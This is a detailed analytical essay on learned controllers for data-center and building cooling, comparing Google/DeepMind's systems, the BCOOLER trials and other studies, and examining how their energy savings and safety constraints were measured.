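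The 2018 post adds some indirect support for calling the system reinforcement learning. Gasparik and colleagues report that the system improved over nine months as it gathered more data while in control. If it was retrained on the results of its own actions, it had the same basic cycle as BCOOLER, whatever its designers called it. The 2016 system was further from this cycle, because its recommendations affected later data only if operators carried them out.

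The patent's main design predicts a single efficiency score for each combination of settings. This is supervised prediction plus search, so the alternative label, model predictive control, doesn't fit well either. Such a design can also be close to reinforcement learning. When a network learns from records to predict average PUE an hour after a change, the operators' later choices during that hour affect the result, just as later actions affect BCOOLER's 15-minute target. The main mathematical difference between the two is the length of the window. Based on the published evidence, Google's system probably belongs to the same family as BCOOLER, but how far ahead it predicted is unknown.

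### A Google server floor with both labels

The fan-and-valve controller that Lazic and colleagues tested on a server floor is separate from the chiller-plant system and clearly passes two of the tests. Lazic and colleagues call the method model-predictive control (MPC) in their paper's title and an application of reinforcement learning "in the wild" in the abstract. Later surveys classify it both ways, with *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) treating it as reinforcement learning and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) as MPC.

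The system predicts the readings 30 seconds ahead with a linear model:

x[t] = Σ Aₖ x[t−k] + Σ Bₖ u[t−k] + C d[t−1], with k from 1 to 5

Here x contains the air temperatures and pressures, u the fan speeds and valve openings, and d the conditions the controller cannot change, such as server power and the temperature of the incoming water. The matrices A, B and C contain the learned weights. The model uses five steps of history, which cover two and a half minutes. Each prediction uses only nearby sensors and air handlers, and similar locations share weights, which reduces the data needed.

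Every 30 seconds, the software chains these predictions into a longer forecast, assuming that server load and water temperature stay constant. It then looks for the sequence of fan and valve settings that keeps temperatures and pressures close to their targets with the least fan power and water, and applies the first settings in that sequence. This is model predictive control (MPC). It is also reinforcement learning in the broad sense, because the model started out predicting no change and learned from three hours of random trials that the system ran itself within a limited range.

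The table gives the average costs of fan power and water behind the 7 and 27 percent differences mentioned earlier:

| Training data | Average cost near the targets | Average cost, all data |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of deliberate random exploration | 110.2 | 115.9 |
| One week of records from the existing controllers | 117.9 | 116.6 |
| Three hours without deliberate exploration | 140.4 | 139.9 |

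Those percentages come from the first column of costs, which covers only times when temperature and pressure were close to their targets. Across all the data, the advantage over a week of ordinary records almost disappears. Lazic and colleagues warn against comparing those unadjusted figures because the controllers met their targets to different degrees and faced different conditions.

A conference reviewer of Lazic and colleagues' paper objected that the incoming water temperature was quite different when the third model was tested. Water above 20.5°C accounted for about 75 percent of that model's data in the adjusted comparison, against 38 percent for the first model. The paper's breakdown by water temperature and server load partly addresses this. The first model had the lowest cost in all four combinations, and reweighting the third model's results to the first model's mix of conditions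 only shrinks the cost gap between them from 27 to about 24 percent. However, each model was tested for only one day on one floor.

The same reviewer said the paper made a limited contribution to theory and method, and described it as mainly a demonstration that existing techniques work in a data center. Another reviewer wanted a comparison with DeepMind's earlier system, or at least a discussion of why one was impossible.

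In a further test, the learned controller ran for a day with the same targets as the existing controllers, and the researchers compared the results with a week of ordinary operation. The learned controller's objective, which uses squared fan and valve settings, averaged 116.7, against 142.2 for the existing controllers. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites this 17.9 percent reduction. But the saving in money was 6 percent with the same targets, and about 9 percent when the learned controller regulated the cold-aisle temperature directly. The existing controllers were cheaper when the incoming water was cool and the server load was light.

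### What depends on the label

The most important practical difference is how many decisions ahead a controller can take into account. The published designs vary widely:

| Controller | Time between decisions | How far the energy or cost forecast reaches | Decisions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind patent, main design | for example, one hour | for example, one hour | 1 |
| DeepMind patent, day-long variant | one hour | one day | 24 |
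| Google's data centers, 2018 | 5 minutes | unpublished | unknown |
| BCOOLER | 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 3 |
| Google server floor | 30 seconds | unpublished | unknown |

The patent's day-long variant would be planning over many steps by any definition. It would predict PUE over the next day, assuming the system keeps taking the best action every hour, so it could accept a higher PUE in one hour to get a lower PUE over the day. The patent describes this as something the system can do, but no public source shows that Google used it. If the 2018 system kept the patent's one-hour forecast while acting every five minutes, each forecast would cover 12 decisions, four times as many as BCOOLER's.

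Suppose cooling a building's water a little further before a hot afternoon uses an extra 10 kWh in the next 15 minutes and saves 25 kWh over the following three hours. A controller whose horizon covered both periods would count a net saving of 15 kWh. BCOOLER would count only the extra 10 kWh and reject the action. It might cool the water early for some other reason, but it could not learn to do so for the later saving. The short horizon suits most of the settings the model controls, since a new water-flow setpoint takes effect within about five minutes. Hand-written rules continued to govern decisions with longer effects, such as how many chillers to run.

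BCOOLER's short horizon also limits what its trial can show. The trial is evidence that a learned controller can choose settings a few minutes ahead on real machinery. It provides very little evidence about controllers that accept losses now for gains hours or days later, because BCOOLER judged actions by the next 15 minutes and had no way to value such a trade. AlphaGo, to which the system is compared, discovered long strategies by playing huge numbers of practice games against itself and judging moves by whether they led to a win at the end of the game. BCOOLER had no simulator and collected only about 300 examples a day from a single plant.

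Calling the system mere prediction would also be misleading. Rawat notes that a supervised model is enough when an agent's actions do not affect the process that generates its data. In a cooling plant they do, so a wrong prediction can keep BCOOLER from collecting the records that would correct it. When nobody acts on a forecasting model, its errors do not affect which data it receives next.

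## What the reported energy savings measure

An energy saving is the difference between what a plant used under a new controller and what it would have used under the old one. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, write it as

saving = E(π₀, μ₀) − E(π, μ₀)

where E is the facility's energy use, π₀ the existing controller, π the learned one and μ₀ the demand for computing. Demand is the same in both terms, so a quiet week does not count as a saving. But only one controller can run the plant at a time. The meters supply one of the two terms, and someone has to estimate the other from different hours, days or years.

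The periods used for comparison are never quite alike. In 2018 the average PUE of Google's fleet rose from 1.10 in the first quarter to 1.13 in the third and fell back to 1.10 in the fourth, a seasonal pattern that recurs in most years. Load also matters, because chillers are less efficient when lightly loaded. If a technician cleans a chiller halfway through a test, the second half will look more efficient whichever controller is running. A fair comparison also requires the same level of cooling, since any controller can save energy by letting a building get warmer.

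### The test day in 2016

Evans and Gao reported that the recommendation system consistently cut cooling energy by 40 percent, which they equated with a 15 percent cut in PUE overhead. Earlier in the same post they wrote "up to 40 percent", a weaker claim because it describes only the best result. Their evidence is a graph from what they call a typical day of testing at one live data center, in which PUE drops sharply when the recommendations are turned on and jumps back when they are turned off. They added that the site reached its lowest PUE ever.

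The graph is good evidence that the recommendations had some effect, because PUE fell when they were turned on and rose when they were turned off, and weather and server load rarely jump at exactly those moments. The graph is much weaker evidence for the size of the effect over a year. Evans and Gao picked the day, and they do not name the site, give the number of days tested or describe how the plant ran with the recommendations off. The water in the pipes and tanks also stores heat, so readings just after a switch partly reflect how the plant was controlled before it.

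*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* mentions criticism that the 40 percent claim lacks peer review and reproducibility, citing Lazic and colleagues. The citation is odd, because the introduction to Lazic and colleagues' paper credits DeepMind with demonstrating that machine learning can improve PUE. The criticism is still fair. Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining how they achieved the 40 percent figure, but the BCOOLER paper, published six years later, reports savings only for the two Trane buildings.

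### From cooling energy to total energy

The two percentages from 2016 imply that cooling made up 37.5 percent of the overhead energy. A 40 percent cut in cooling energy reduced the overhead by 15 percent, and 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375. The rest of the overhead was electrical losses and other uses that the system did not change.

Evans and Gao did not publish the site's PUE. Google's fleet average at the time was 1.12, and for a site at that level the figures work out as follows, per 100 kWh of computing:

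| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 100 kWh | 100 kWh |
| Cooling | 4.5 kWh | 2.7 kWh |
| Other overhead | 7.5 kWh | 7.5 kWh |
| Total | 112 kWh | 110.2 kWh |
| PUE | 1.12 | 1.10 |

The site saves 1.8 kWh out of 112, or about 1.6 percent of its total energy. For other sites, the share saved is 0.15 × (PUE − 1) ÷ PUE, so buildings that start out less efficient save a larger share.

The 15 percent is therefore a cut in overhead, not in total energy. At a PUE of 1.12, eliminating all overhead, including cooling, would save only 10.7 percent of total energy. Some accounts omit the word "overhead". Data Centre Magazine (2026) gives the figure as a 15 percent improvement in overall PUE and applies it to Google's global fleet. A 15 percent cut would lower a PUE of 1.12 to 0.95, but PUE cannot be below 1.

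Another early figure seems too high, though by less. Bloomberg's interview with Hassabis, excerpted in a blog post of July 20, 2016, put the cut in the data centers' power usage at "several percentage points". The highest twelve-month PUE that Google reported for any single facility in early 2016 was 1.24, and even there a 15 percent cut in overhead would save only 2.9 percent of total energy.

### From 12 to 30 percent in 2018

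The 2018 figures use a different measure, kW/ton, which is the power needed for each ton of cooling. Gamble and Gao reported that direct control improved it by 12 percent at launch and by around 30 percent nine months later, compared with a historical baseline from before AI control. A plant that had needed 0.60 kW per ton would need 0.42 kW after a 30 percent improvement. If cooling had the same share of overhead as in the 2016 example, that improvement would save about 1.2 percent of a site's total energy.

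Dividing power by tons of cooling partly corrects for load, since a drop in power that only matches a drop in heat removed does not count as a saving. It does not correct for weather. A plant's kW/ton falls in winter under any controller, and Gamble and Gao do not say whether they compared each month with similar weather in the baseline. They also do not say whether the baseline predates the 2016 recommendations or includes them. If it includes them, the 30 percent would come on top of whatever the recommendations had already saved.

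Gamble and Gao's graph plots a "trailing twelve-month" figure from September 2017 to July 2018. Such an average normally evens out seasonal differences, because every window contains one summer and one winter. But the window ending in September 2017 starts in autumn 2016, long before the launch, and they write that the system had been in place for "only a matter of months". There are two plausible ways to calculate the early points, and both make the rising curve harder to interpret.

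The average may cover only the months under AI control. Its first points would then describe late summer and autumn, and later ones would add the winter, when the system had found a new way to save energy. The average would rise with the season even if the controller learned nothing. Alternatively, the window may include months from before the launch, with little or no improvement. The average would then climb as AI months replaced the older ones. A controller that saved a constant 30 percent from its first day would show 7.5 percent after three months, 15 percent after six and 30 percent after twelve.

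Neither possibility fully accounts for the graph. The curve starts at 12 percent, but an average made up mostly of months without AI control should start near zero. It also keeps improving until July, when a purely seasonal gain should have begun to fade. Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to the growing amount of training data, which may well explain part of it, but the graph can't show how much.

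Google also says it deliberately kept the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used, so 30 percent was not meant as an upper limit. For this reason, and because the two figures have different units, baselines and possibly sites, the drop from 40 percent in 2016 to 30 percent in 2018 does not mean that the system got worse.

### The Trane trials

Luo and colleagues compared the controllers much more carefully. At each of the two buildings, BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the chiller plant on alternate days for three months. This gave both controllers similar weather and, because a week has an odd number of days, meant that each ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover so that water cooled by one controller would not count for or against the other.

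The researchers then sorted the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and building load, and compared the two controllers only within each group. They averaged the differences, weighting each group by the time the plant had spent in those conditions. BCOOLER used about 9 percent less energy at one site and 13 percent less at the other, while occupants stayed equally comfortable.

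Weighting by time may slightly overstate BCOOLER's energy savings. Suppose a plant spends half its time at low load, where BCOOLER cuts power from 200 to 160 kW, and half at high load, where it cuts power from 800 to 760 kW. The time-weighted average of the two savings, 20 percent and 5 percent, is 12.5 percent, but the plant's total energy use falls by only 8 percent because it uses most of its energy at high load. Luo and colleagues do not specify whether they averaged percentages or kilowatts. If they averaged percentages, the reduction in energy was probably somewhat below the reported 9 and 13 percent, since BCOOLER's percentage savings were largest at low load.

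It is also unclear whether the reported savings include the hours on BCOOLER's days when the plant had gone back to the rule-based controller, which could happen after a software fault or a constraint violation. If those hours were left out, the figure measures what BCOOLER saves while it is running. A building owner would save less than that if the system is often off.

The rule-based controller was a stronger baseline than usual because engineers had tuned its rules to prepare the buildings for the trial. Luo and colleagues infer that BCOOLER would save more energy at an average plant. That is likely, but an owner with badly tuned rules could get some of the same improvement by paying an engineer to fix them. The comparison with well-tuned rules is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to buy a learned controller.

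BCOOLER's cumulative savings rose during the trial, much as Google's had in 2018. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: the model had more data, engineers fixed software problems, and autumn weather left more room for optimization. They could not separate their effects. Gamble and Gao mention only the additional data when discussing Google's rise, although that period also ran from late summer into winter.

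| | Google, 2016 | Google, 2018 | BCOOLER, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported saving | 40%, or 15% of PUE overhead | 12%, rising to about 30% | 9% and 13% |
| Percentage of | cooling energy | kW/ton | chiller-plant energy |
| Compared with | recommendations switched off | historical performance | tuned rules on alternate days |
| Evidence shown | one day at one site | a rolling average over ten months | three months at each of two sites |

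The BCOOLER trials had the most careful design and reported the smallest savings, which is a reason to be cautious about the larger figures but doesn't prove that they are inflated. Cooling demand in an office or a shopping center changes more from hour to hour than in a Google data center, which makes the plant harder to control, and BCOOLER had only a few months to learn. There were also only two trials, which Rawat describes as field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout".

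### Where the savings came from

Savings this large are physically plausible, because each account describes at least one way to run the plant on less power. The operators who worked with the 2016 recommendations told Gamble and Gao that they had learned to spread the cooling load across more equipment. This saves power with fans and pumps, whose power use rises with roughly the cube of their speed, but not with chillers at low load, so a controller has to choose which machines to run more of.

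Dan Fuenffinger, a Google data-center operator, described seeing the system "take advantage of winter conditions and produce colder than normal water", which reduced the energy needed for cooling inside the building. In cold weather the towers can chill water with very little extra fan power, and colder water lets the pumps, and perhaps the air-handler fans, slow down. Gamble and Gao do not break down the 30 percent saving by machine, so how much of it came from colder water is unknown.

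To explain BCOOLER's savings, Luo and colleagues point to its colder condenser water, which took more power in the cooling towers but less in the chillers. Their evidence is a plot of a few moments with similar weather, load, supply temperature and number of chillers running. In that plot, total power was lower when condenser-water setpoints were lower, which fits the physics but is still a correlation.

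Some of these gains can be kept without a learned controller. Once operators know that spreading the load saves energy, they can write it into the rules. BCOOLER also saved energy by correcting for a thermometer that read 2°F too high, but recalibrating the thermometer would save energy too. If engineers copy the system's best ideas into the rule-based controller, an on/off test will show a shrinking benefit, but in a comparison with historical performance the full saving will still appear to come from the learned system.

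BCOOLER's percentage savings were also largest in cool weather and at low load. They were smaller on hot days with heavy demand, though it still outperformed the rule-based controller then. Luo and colleagues suggest that the machines run close to full capacity on such days, which leaves the controller few options. The trials ran from July to November, so they missed midwinter and most of spring. Savings over a whole year might be higher than either trial showed for a building in a cool climate and lower for one in the tropics.

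### Google's fleet-wide PUE

Google publishes its fleet's average PUE every quarter, so it is tempting to look there for confirmation. The table gives the twelve-month average at the end of each year, from Google's own reports:

| Year | Fleet PUE |
|---|---|
| 2014, 2015, 2016 | 1.12 |
| 2017, 2018 | 1.11 |
| 2019 to 2023 | 1.10 |
| 2024, 2025 | 1.09 |

The figure for the first quarter of 2026 is also 1.09. Overhead therefore fell from 0.12 to 0.09 in eleven years, a reduction of about a quarter, although because of rounding it could be 17 to 32 percent. A 15 percent cut in overhead at every site would have lowered the average from 1.12 to 1.10, and the average did reach 1.10 at the end of 2019.

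The match proves very little, because Google's list of campuses grew from 13 in mid-2016 to 35 in early 2026. Newer campuses are often more efficient by design. The one in Lancaster, Ohio, for example, had a PUE of 1.04 in its first published quarter. According to S&P Global (2026), Google's data centers used 42 TWh of electricity in 2025, more than double the 2022 figure, so recent averages mostly describe capacity that did not exist when DeepMind began its work. The average would have fallen as the newer campuses opened even if Google had not changed how it controlled the older ones.

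The series can't be used to refute the claim either. Google never claimed that the system was running everywhere, and in 2018 Gamble and Gao wrote only that it was operating in "multiple" data centers. A limited rollout is consistent with the average staying at 1.12 until the third quarter of 2017, more than a year after the first announcement. If the system had covered a tenth of the fleet's load, a 15 percent cut in overhead there would have lowered the average by about 0.002, which could be hidden by rounding because Google reports the figure to the nearest 0.01.

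PUE figures for individual campuses do not show the system's effect either. Between the third quarters of 2016 and 2018, the twelve-month PUE fell from 1.21 to 1.18 in Singapore and rose from 1.10 to 1.14 at Google's first campus in Council Bluffs, Iowa, but Google has not published which sites used the system or when they started. Even with that information, other influences on PUE would make the system's effect hard to isolate. For example, Google attributed one facility's twelve-month PUE of 1.31 in 2015 to a low computing load, which raises PUE because some overhead is fixed.

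Testing the claim would require hourly records from named sites, including when the system was in control. Google has those records but has not released them.

### Measurements from outside Google

The 2016 result is still the industry's best-known benchmark, according to *AI cooling optimization* (2026) by Uptime Institute, which certifies and studies data centers. The institute warns that double-digit savings figures are not always directly comparable and may be a poor guide to what operators could save at their own sites.

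Such figures easily lose their context. One of the institute's earlier notes, *The intelligent loop* (Talib, 2025), lists savings of 11 to 15 percent at Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre among examples of AI in live use. The upper figure appears to come from *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which reports a saving of about 15 percent on a recorded data trace from that center. The researchers calculated what their algorithm would have saved under a particular limit on the temperature of the air entering the servers, but did not use it to run the plant.

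The most informative recent measurement comes from a different system, in China. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller that learned entirely from past records. It set the fans and water valves of the air-cooling units in two server rooms of a large commercial data center. They report energy savings of 14 to 21 percent. The result is independent of Google but not of the people who built the controller. The team included employees of Global Data Solutions, which also helped fund the work.

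Unlike Google, Zhan and colleagues published the underlying power readings. In one room, the cooling units drew 37.2 kW under the existing controllers while the servers drew 617 kW. Under the learned controller, the cooling units drew 30.1 kW for almost the same server load. The ratio of cooling to server energy fell 20 percent, but the 7 kW saved equals only about 1.2 percent of the servers' power.

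The most trustworthy comparisons are from early May, when the two controllers ran on consecutive days at similar hours and the savings were 14 to 18 percent. The savings of 20 and 21 percent compare a few hours in May with one or two days in late October and November, when the water arriving from the chiller plant may have been colder. In early May the learned controller ran only some of the units in each room. The savings grew in further tests as it took over more of them, as one would expect if the controller was causing the improvement.

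Zhan and colleagues counted only the energy of the air-cooling units. Their controller slowed the fans and opened the cold-water valves slightly more, which moves some of the work to pumps and chillers elsewhere in the building. They acknowledge that opening the valves further could marginally increase energy use there, but their headline figure excludes it. BCOOLER's figures cover the chiller plant but omit the air handlers, whose fans may have to work harder when the plant supplies warmer water.

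Their controller also did better at high server load, unlike BCOOLER, which did better at low load. The existing controllers in the server rooms often held fan speeds almost constant, so energy could be saved even when the rooms were busy. A rule of thumb about load from one kind of cooling equipment may therefore not apply to another.

Field tests like these are rare. Ullah and colleagues classified 28 studies of data-center control and found that 18 relied on simulation alone and only 5 used physical hardware or a working facility. These counts are approximate because they read abstracts rather than full papers, and only one person coded each study. They also cite a review in which reported savings ranged from 2 to 89 percent for machine learning and from 5 to 90 percent for simpler heuristics, ranges too wide to show which method saves more.

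None of the 28 studies accounted for water. Cooling towers cool by evaporating water, and *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency for the top twenty global data center operators* notes that using more water on site can often lower PUE. A controller that relies more on its towers may therefore save electricity partly by evaporating more water. Neither Google's posts nor the BCOOLER paper gives figures for water use.

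Ullah and colleagues also propose subtracting a rebound term, the extra energy people use because efficiency has made computing cheaper. They have not measured it, but it is probably small for cooling control, which saves only a small part of the cost of computing. Demand grows far more for other reasons. A 1.6 percent saving on all 42 TWh that Google's data centers used in 2025 would be about 0.7 TWh, while their consumption grew by almost 12 TWh that year.

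## Limits on actions and limits on outcomes

BCOOLER's reward depends only on energy use, so engineers gave it a list of limits to keep the building cool and the equipment safe. Some limits apply to the commands it sends, and the rest to the sensor readings that follow.

### Commands and consequences

An action constraint limits the command itself. The example that Luo and colleagues give is a chiller setpoint of at most 42°F. An observation constraint limits a later sensor reading, and their example is a water temperature that must stay at or below 45°F. Formally, BCOOLER looks for the policy that will

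maximize E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T]

subject to

x ≤ aₜ ≤ y at every step t, and

c(sₜ, …, s_Tc) ≤ u

The controller minimizes expected energy use while keeping every command aₜ between a lowest value x and a highest value y, and keeping a function c of future sensor readings at or below a limit u. For the water temperature, c is the highest reading and u is 45°F. The energy sum and the sensor limit have separate horizons, T and T_c, because a command can affect energy and temperature over different lengths of time. In the trials, both horizons were 15 minutes.

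Software can check an action constraint exactly. A candidate that sets the chiller to 43°F fails the 42°F limit whatever the weather, and the controller discards it before it reaches the plant. Software can't check the 45°F limit on the water leaving the chiller in the same way, because that temperature hasn't been measured yet. Suppose the controller sets the chiller to 42°F and the building's load then rises beyond what the chiller can carry. The water leaves at 46°F even with the chiller at full power, which breaks the outcome limit although every command was within its own limit.

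The guarantee on commands covers only the value that BCOOLER sends. The local control system may change that value before passing it on, and the machine may fail to reach it. The permitted ranges were also wide. At one facility they ran from 40 to 100°F for the cooling-tower water and from 700 to 5,400 gallons a minute for the condenser water, so many permitted combinations would have cooled the building badly.

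The same division exists in electricity grids. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024) write in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* that keeping a learned controller's commands within limits is straightforward, and that the main difficulty is keeping the resulting voltages and power flows within limits. They add that a method with a mathematical guarantee may still break its limits on real equipment, because the real system differs from the simulation.

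### Penalties, averages and predictions

These difficulties were known before BCOOLER. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) listed nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulation, including safety constraints, and gave data-center cooling plants as an example of a system too complex to model properly. A follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020), turned the list into simulated tests. Mankowitz and two of his co-authors on that paper later worked on BCOOLER.

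The usual formulation in 2019 capped the total or average amount of violation over time, which allows brief excursions. Readings of 44, 44 and 47°F average 45°F, so they satisfy an average limit of 45°F even though one is two degrees over. BCOOLER's limit applies to the highest reading in the window, so these readings would violate it.

Another option is a penalty, which lets the controller exceed a limit but reduces its reward when it does. This might have suited BCOOLER, because small violations were acceptable, but Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get specific penalty values. A facility manager can easily judge that 46°F water is too warm, but would find it much harder to say how many kilowatt-hours the plant should use to avoid ten minutes of it, and to do the same for every other limit. It was impossible to guarantee that future readings would stay within absolute limits, so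 the designers settled on a controller that meets the limits if its predictions are right, with a margin for disagreement among its networks. They adjusted it by hand where that was not enough.

Zhan and colleagues did use penalties for the fans and valves they controlled in two Chinese server rooms. For each cold-aisle sensor, the reward falls in proportion to

ln(1 + exp(T − L))

where T is the temperature and L the threshold. If temperatures are in degrees Celsius, this comes to about 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The penalty therefore starts before the limit and then grows by roughly one for each further degree. Zhan and colleagues calculated its weight from historical data, so nobody had to put a price on a degree of overheating. On a small test rig, making the weight five or ten times larger barely changed energy use,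 and the temperature stayed below the threshold each time.

The researchers report no violations in more than 2,000 hours of live operation. This is good evidence that penalties can work, but the cold aisles stayed well below their 25°C threshold, so the controller was rarely close to exceeding it. On the test rig, they lowered the threshold to 22°C and tried other algorithms. Two of these kept energy use low but controlled the temperature poorly. One of the two was the algorithm behind the 15 percent saving calculated for Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre.

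A newer approach first tests each command on a simulated plant. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live sensor data. When the twin predicts that a command will break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest command it classifies as safe. In a case study based on a real data center, the best controller used 4.09 percent less cooling energy than standard rules and always kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C.

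However, those results come from the twin, so they show that the controller respected the limits in the model it was trained in. Zhang and colleagues report that the twin's average error was under 3 percent for each of six quantities, but they do not report its error for the temperature of the air entering the servers.

### Writing down what managers know

BCOOLER had 59 action constraints and 24 observation constraints. The designers wrote them before the trials, based on their earlier experience and long discussions with Trane and the facility managers. The managers could look at a plant and tell whether something was wrong, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance, let alone in mathematical form. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had warned in 2019 that operators often assume safety constraints without specifying them. Violations are also so rare in a plant's records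 that an algorithm can learn little about them from past data.

Some of the limits were complicated. One had the form

t₁ ≤ min(h₃, 3 + max(h₁, min(l₁, l₁ + (h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) × (o₁ − l₂))))

where t₁ is a measured temperature and the other letters are a mixture of measurements and values the manager chose. Luo and colleagues do not explain it further, but it has the shape of a sliding limit. As o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂, the limit falls from l₁ to h₁, with an allowance of three degrees and a ceiling of h₃. Suppose o₁ is the outdoor temperature and the sliding value falls from 48°F on a 60°F day to 42°F on an 80°F day. On a 70°F day it is 45°F, and the allowance raises the limit to 48°F. A limit like this depends on two sensors, so an error in the outdoor thermometer would move the limit itself.

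Under the first list of constraints, BCOOLER had no permitted action left at some steps and returned control to the rules. The engineers traced this to constraints that were each reasonable but impossible to satisfy together. For example, suppose one constraint requires at least 1,500 gallons a minute of condenser water for each running chiller, and another allows at most 1,400 for each running tower. With two chillers and two towers running, the first requires at least 3,000 gallons a minute and the second allows at most 2,800.

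Other limits were stricter than the plant's normal operation. When the engineers compared BCOOLER's decisions with those of the rule-based controller, they several times found the controller taking actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its constraints had allowed them. They worked with Trane to relax those limits. This was reasonable because the plant had already run that way, but an action that was safe when the rule-based controller took it may not be safe in other conditions.

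Both kinds of mistake are easy to notice, because a limit that is too strict stops the controller or wastes energy. With a missing or loose limit, the controller keeps running and may save more energy until someone notices the harm. Mismatched units could have the same effect, and the team found sensors that reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. If a limit meant as 45°F is checked against a thermometer that reports in Celsius, the controller could deliver water at up to 113°F without a recorded violation.

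### How often the limits held

For one of the two trials, Luo and colleagues show how often each controller met each observation constraint. BCOOLER met them most of the time, at about the same rate as the rule-based controller. This supports the reported savings, because a controller could easily save energy by breaking its temperature limits more often.

The violation rate is limited evidence of safety, partly because it does not distinguish half a degree over the limit for five minutes from five degrees over for an hour. Some limits were so tight that both BCOOLER and the controller it was compared with broke them. Control was also taken away from BCOOLER if it exceeded a limit by more than a set tolerance, which probably cut short its worst violations. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had recommended counting violations separately for each constraint and following the counts over time. The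 published comparison separates the constraints but averages over the whole trial, so it can't show whether BCOOLER broke more limits in its early weeks.

Separate counts matter because a controller can improve average performance while breaking a particular limit more often. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) compares a learned controller with rule-based control of an Australian university's chillers. The learned controller delivered 8.8 units of cooling per unit of electricity, compared with 8.0 under rule-based control, and ran the chillers at a slightly higher average load. But it also broke the minimum-load limit more often, for short periods when the campus needed less than 300 kW of cooling.

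The trade-off between energy and temperature is larger in *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid-cooled data centers. One learned controller, which could not adjust the coolant valves, used 13 percent less power for cooling than standard rules did, but it kept temperatures in the ideal range only 65 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the rules. A version that could adjust the valves matched the rules on temperature and used 10 percent less power than they did.

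### Decisions left to rules

BCOOLER's designers did not give the learned model decisions that commit the plant for much longer than its 15-minute forecast.

| Decision | How far ahead it matters | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Water-flow setpoint | about 5 minutes | learned model |
| Most other settings | 5 to 15 minutes | learned model |
| Number of chillers running | at least 2 hours | hand-written rules |
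| Order in which chillers switch on and off | weeks | not under BCOOLER's control |

Because of the two-hour minimum between switches, choosing how many chillers to run requires a longer forecast. Suppose a plant has two chillers that can each carry 500 tons, and at 2:00 p.m. the load dips to 450. A 15-minute forecast would favor turning one off, since the other can carry the load alone. If the load climbs to 600 tons at 3:30, the running chiller can't carry it, and the other can't restart until 4:00. For that half hour, the action constraint that protects the chiller would prevent the plant from meeting the observation constraint on water temperature.

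Leaving this decision to hand-written rules avoids relying on the model for a forecast it cannot make, but it also limits the possible savings. If the plant runs one chiller too many under those rules, better setpoints can recover only part of the wasted energy.

The order of the chillers posed the same problem over a longer period. It could change only every few weeks, and the plant had to balance running time among the machines over several weeks. The controller would have needed a forecast of similar length to know whether an order would meet that requirement, so the designers left the decision out of BCOOLER.

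Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, describe four roles for reinforcement learning in a building's controls. It can tune an existing feedback loop, replace the loop, work with model-predictive control, or supply setpoints and schedules to lower-level controllers. They argue that engineers have to justify the choice for each plant. BCOOLER had the fourth role, supplying setpoints but making only some of the scheduling decisions.

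### When two thermometers disagree

An accurate forecast of a sensor reading keeps the plant within its limits only if the sensor is right. For example, a supply thermometer read 2°F lower than a chiller's own thermometer, so BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F to get a supply reading of 45°F. In doing so, it relied on the supply thermometer being correct.

Luo and colleagues present this as an improvement, and it is one if the chiller's thermometer was wrong. They do not say which of the two was at fault. As a thought experiment, suppose that the chiller's thermometer was accurate and the supply thermometer read 2°F low. The same learned behavior would then break the limit:

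| Chiller setpoint | Supply reading | True temperature if the chiller's thermometer reads high | True temperature if the supply thermometer reads low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45°F | 43°F | 43°F | 45°F |
| 47°F | 45°F | 45°F | 47°F |

In the last column, the building receives 47°F water although the plant's records show that it met the limit. The two thermometers give the same readings in both cases, so comparing them cannot reveal which one is wrong. The harm would probably be modest here. If the return water may reach 59°F, a coil needs about 17 percent more water at 47°F than at 45°F to provide the same maximum cooling. A similar error in a hotter or more fragile system could do much more harm.

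The problem arises because BCOOLER saves energy by making the water as warm as the limit allows. A rule that always set this chiller to 45°F would have stayed within the limit in both cases, because it left two degrees of apparent slack. A controller that lets the water warm until the measured temperature reaches the limit uses that slack whether or not it is real. If the supply thermometer reads high, the controller wastes some energy on extra cooling, but if it reads low, the water exceeds the limit.

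Slow drift would be especially hard to notice. If the supply thermometer read a further tenth of a degree too low each week, daily retraining would let the setpoint creep upward by about the same amount, with no sudden change. The data problems that Luo and colleagues looked for included missing values, physically implausible readings, sudden jumps and stuck sensors, none of which describes a small, steady error. Disagreement among the ten networks would not reveal the drift either, because they all learn from the same thermometer.

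An action constraint offers some protection here. The 42°F limit is only an illustration and cannot have applied when BCOOLER chose 47°F. With that limit, the true water temperature would have been 40 or 42°F, depending on which thermometer was wrong. As long as the chiller could carry the load, the water would have exceeded 45°F only if the chiller's thermometer read more than 3°F too low. The action constraint does not depend on the supply thermometer or the learned model, but it would also have prevented a legitimate saving if the chiller's thermometer was the faulty one.

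Engineers can find such a gap by comparing the two thermometers when only one chiller is running, since they should then read almost the same. Luo and colleagues plot this comparison and show one gap changing abruptly after someone recalibrated the chillers' sensors. To find out which thermometer is wrong, engineers have to check both against a reliable reference.

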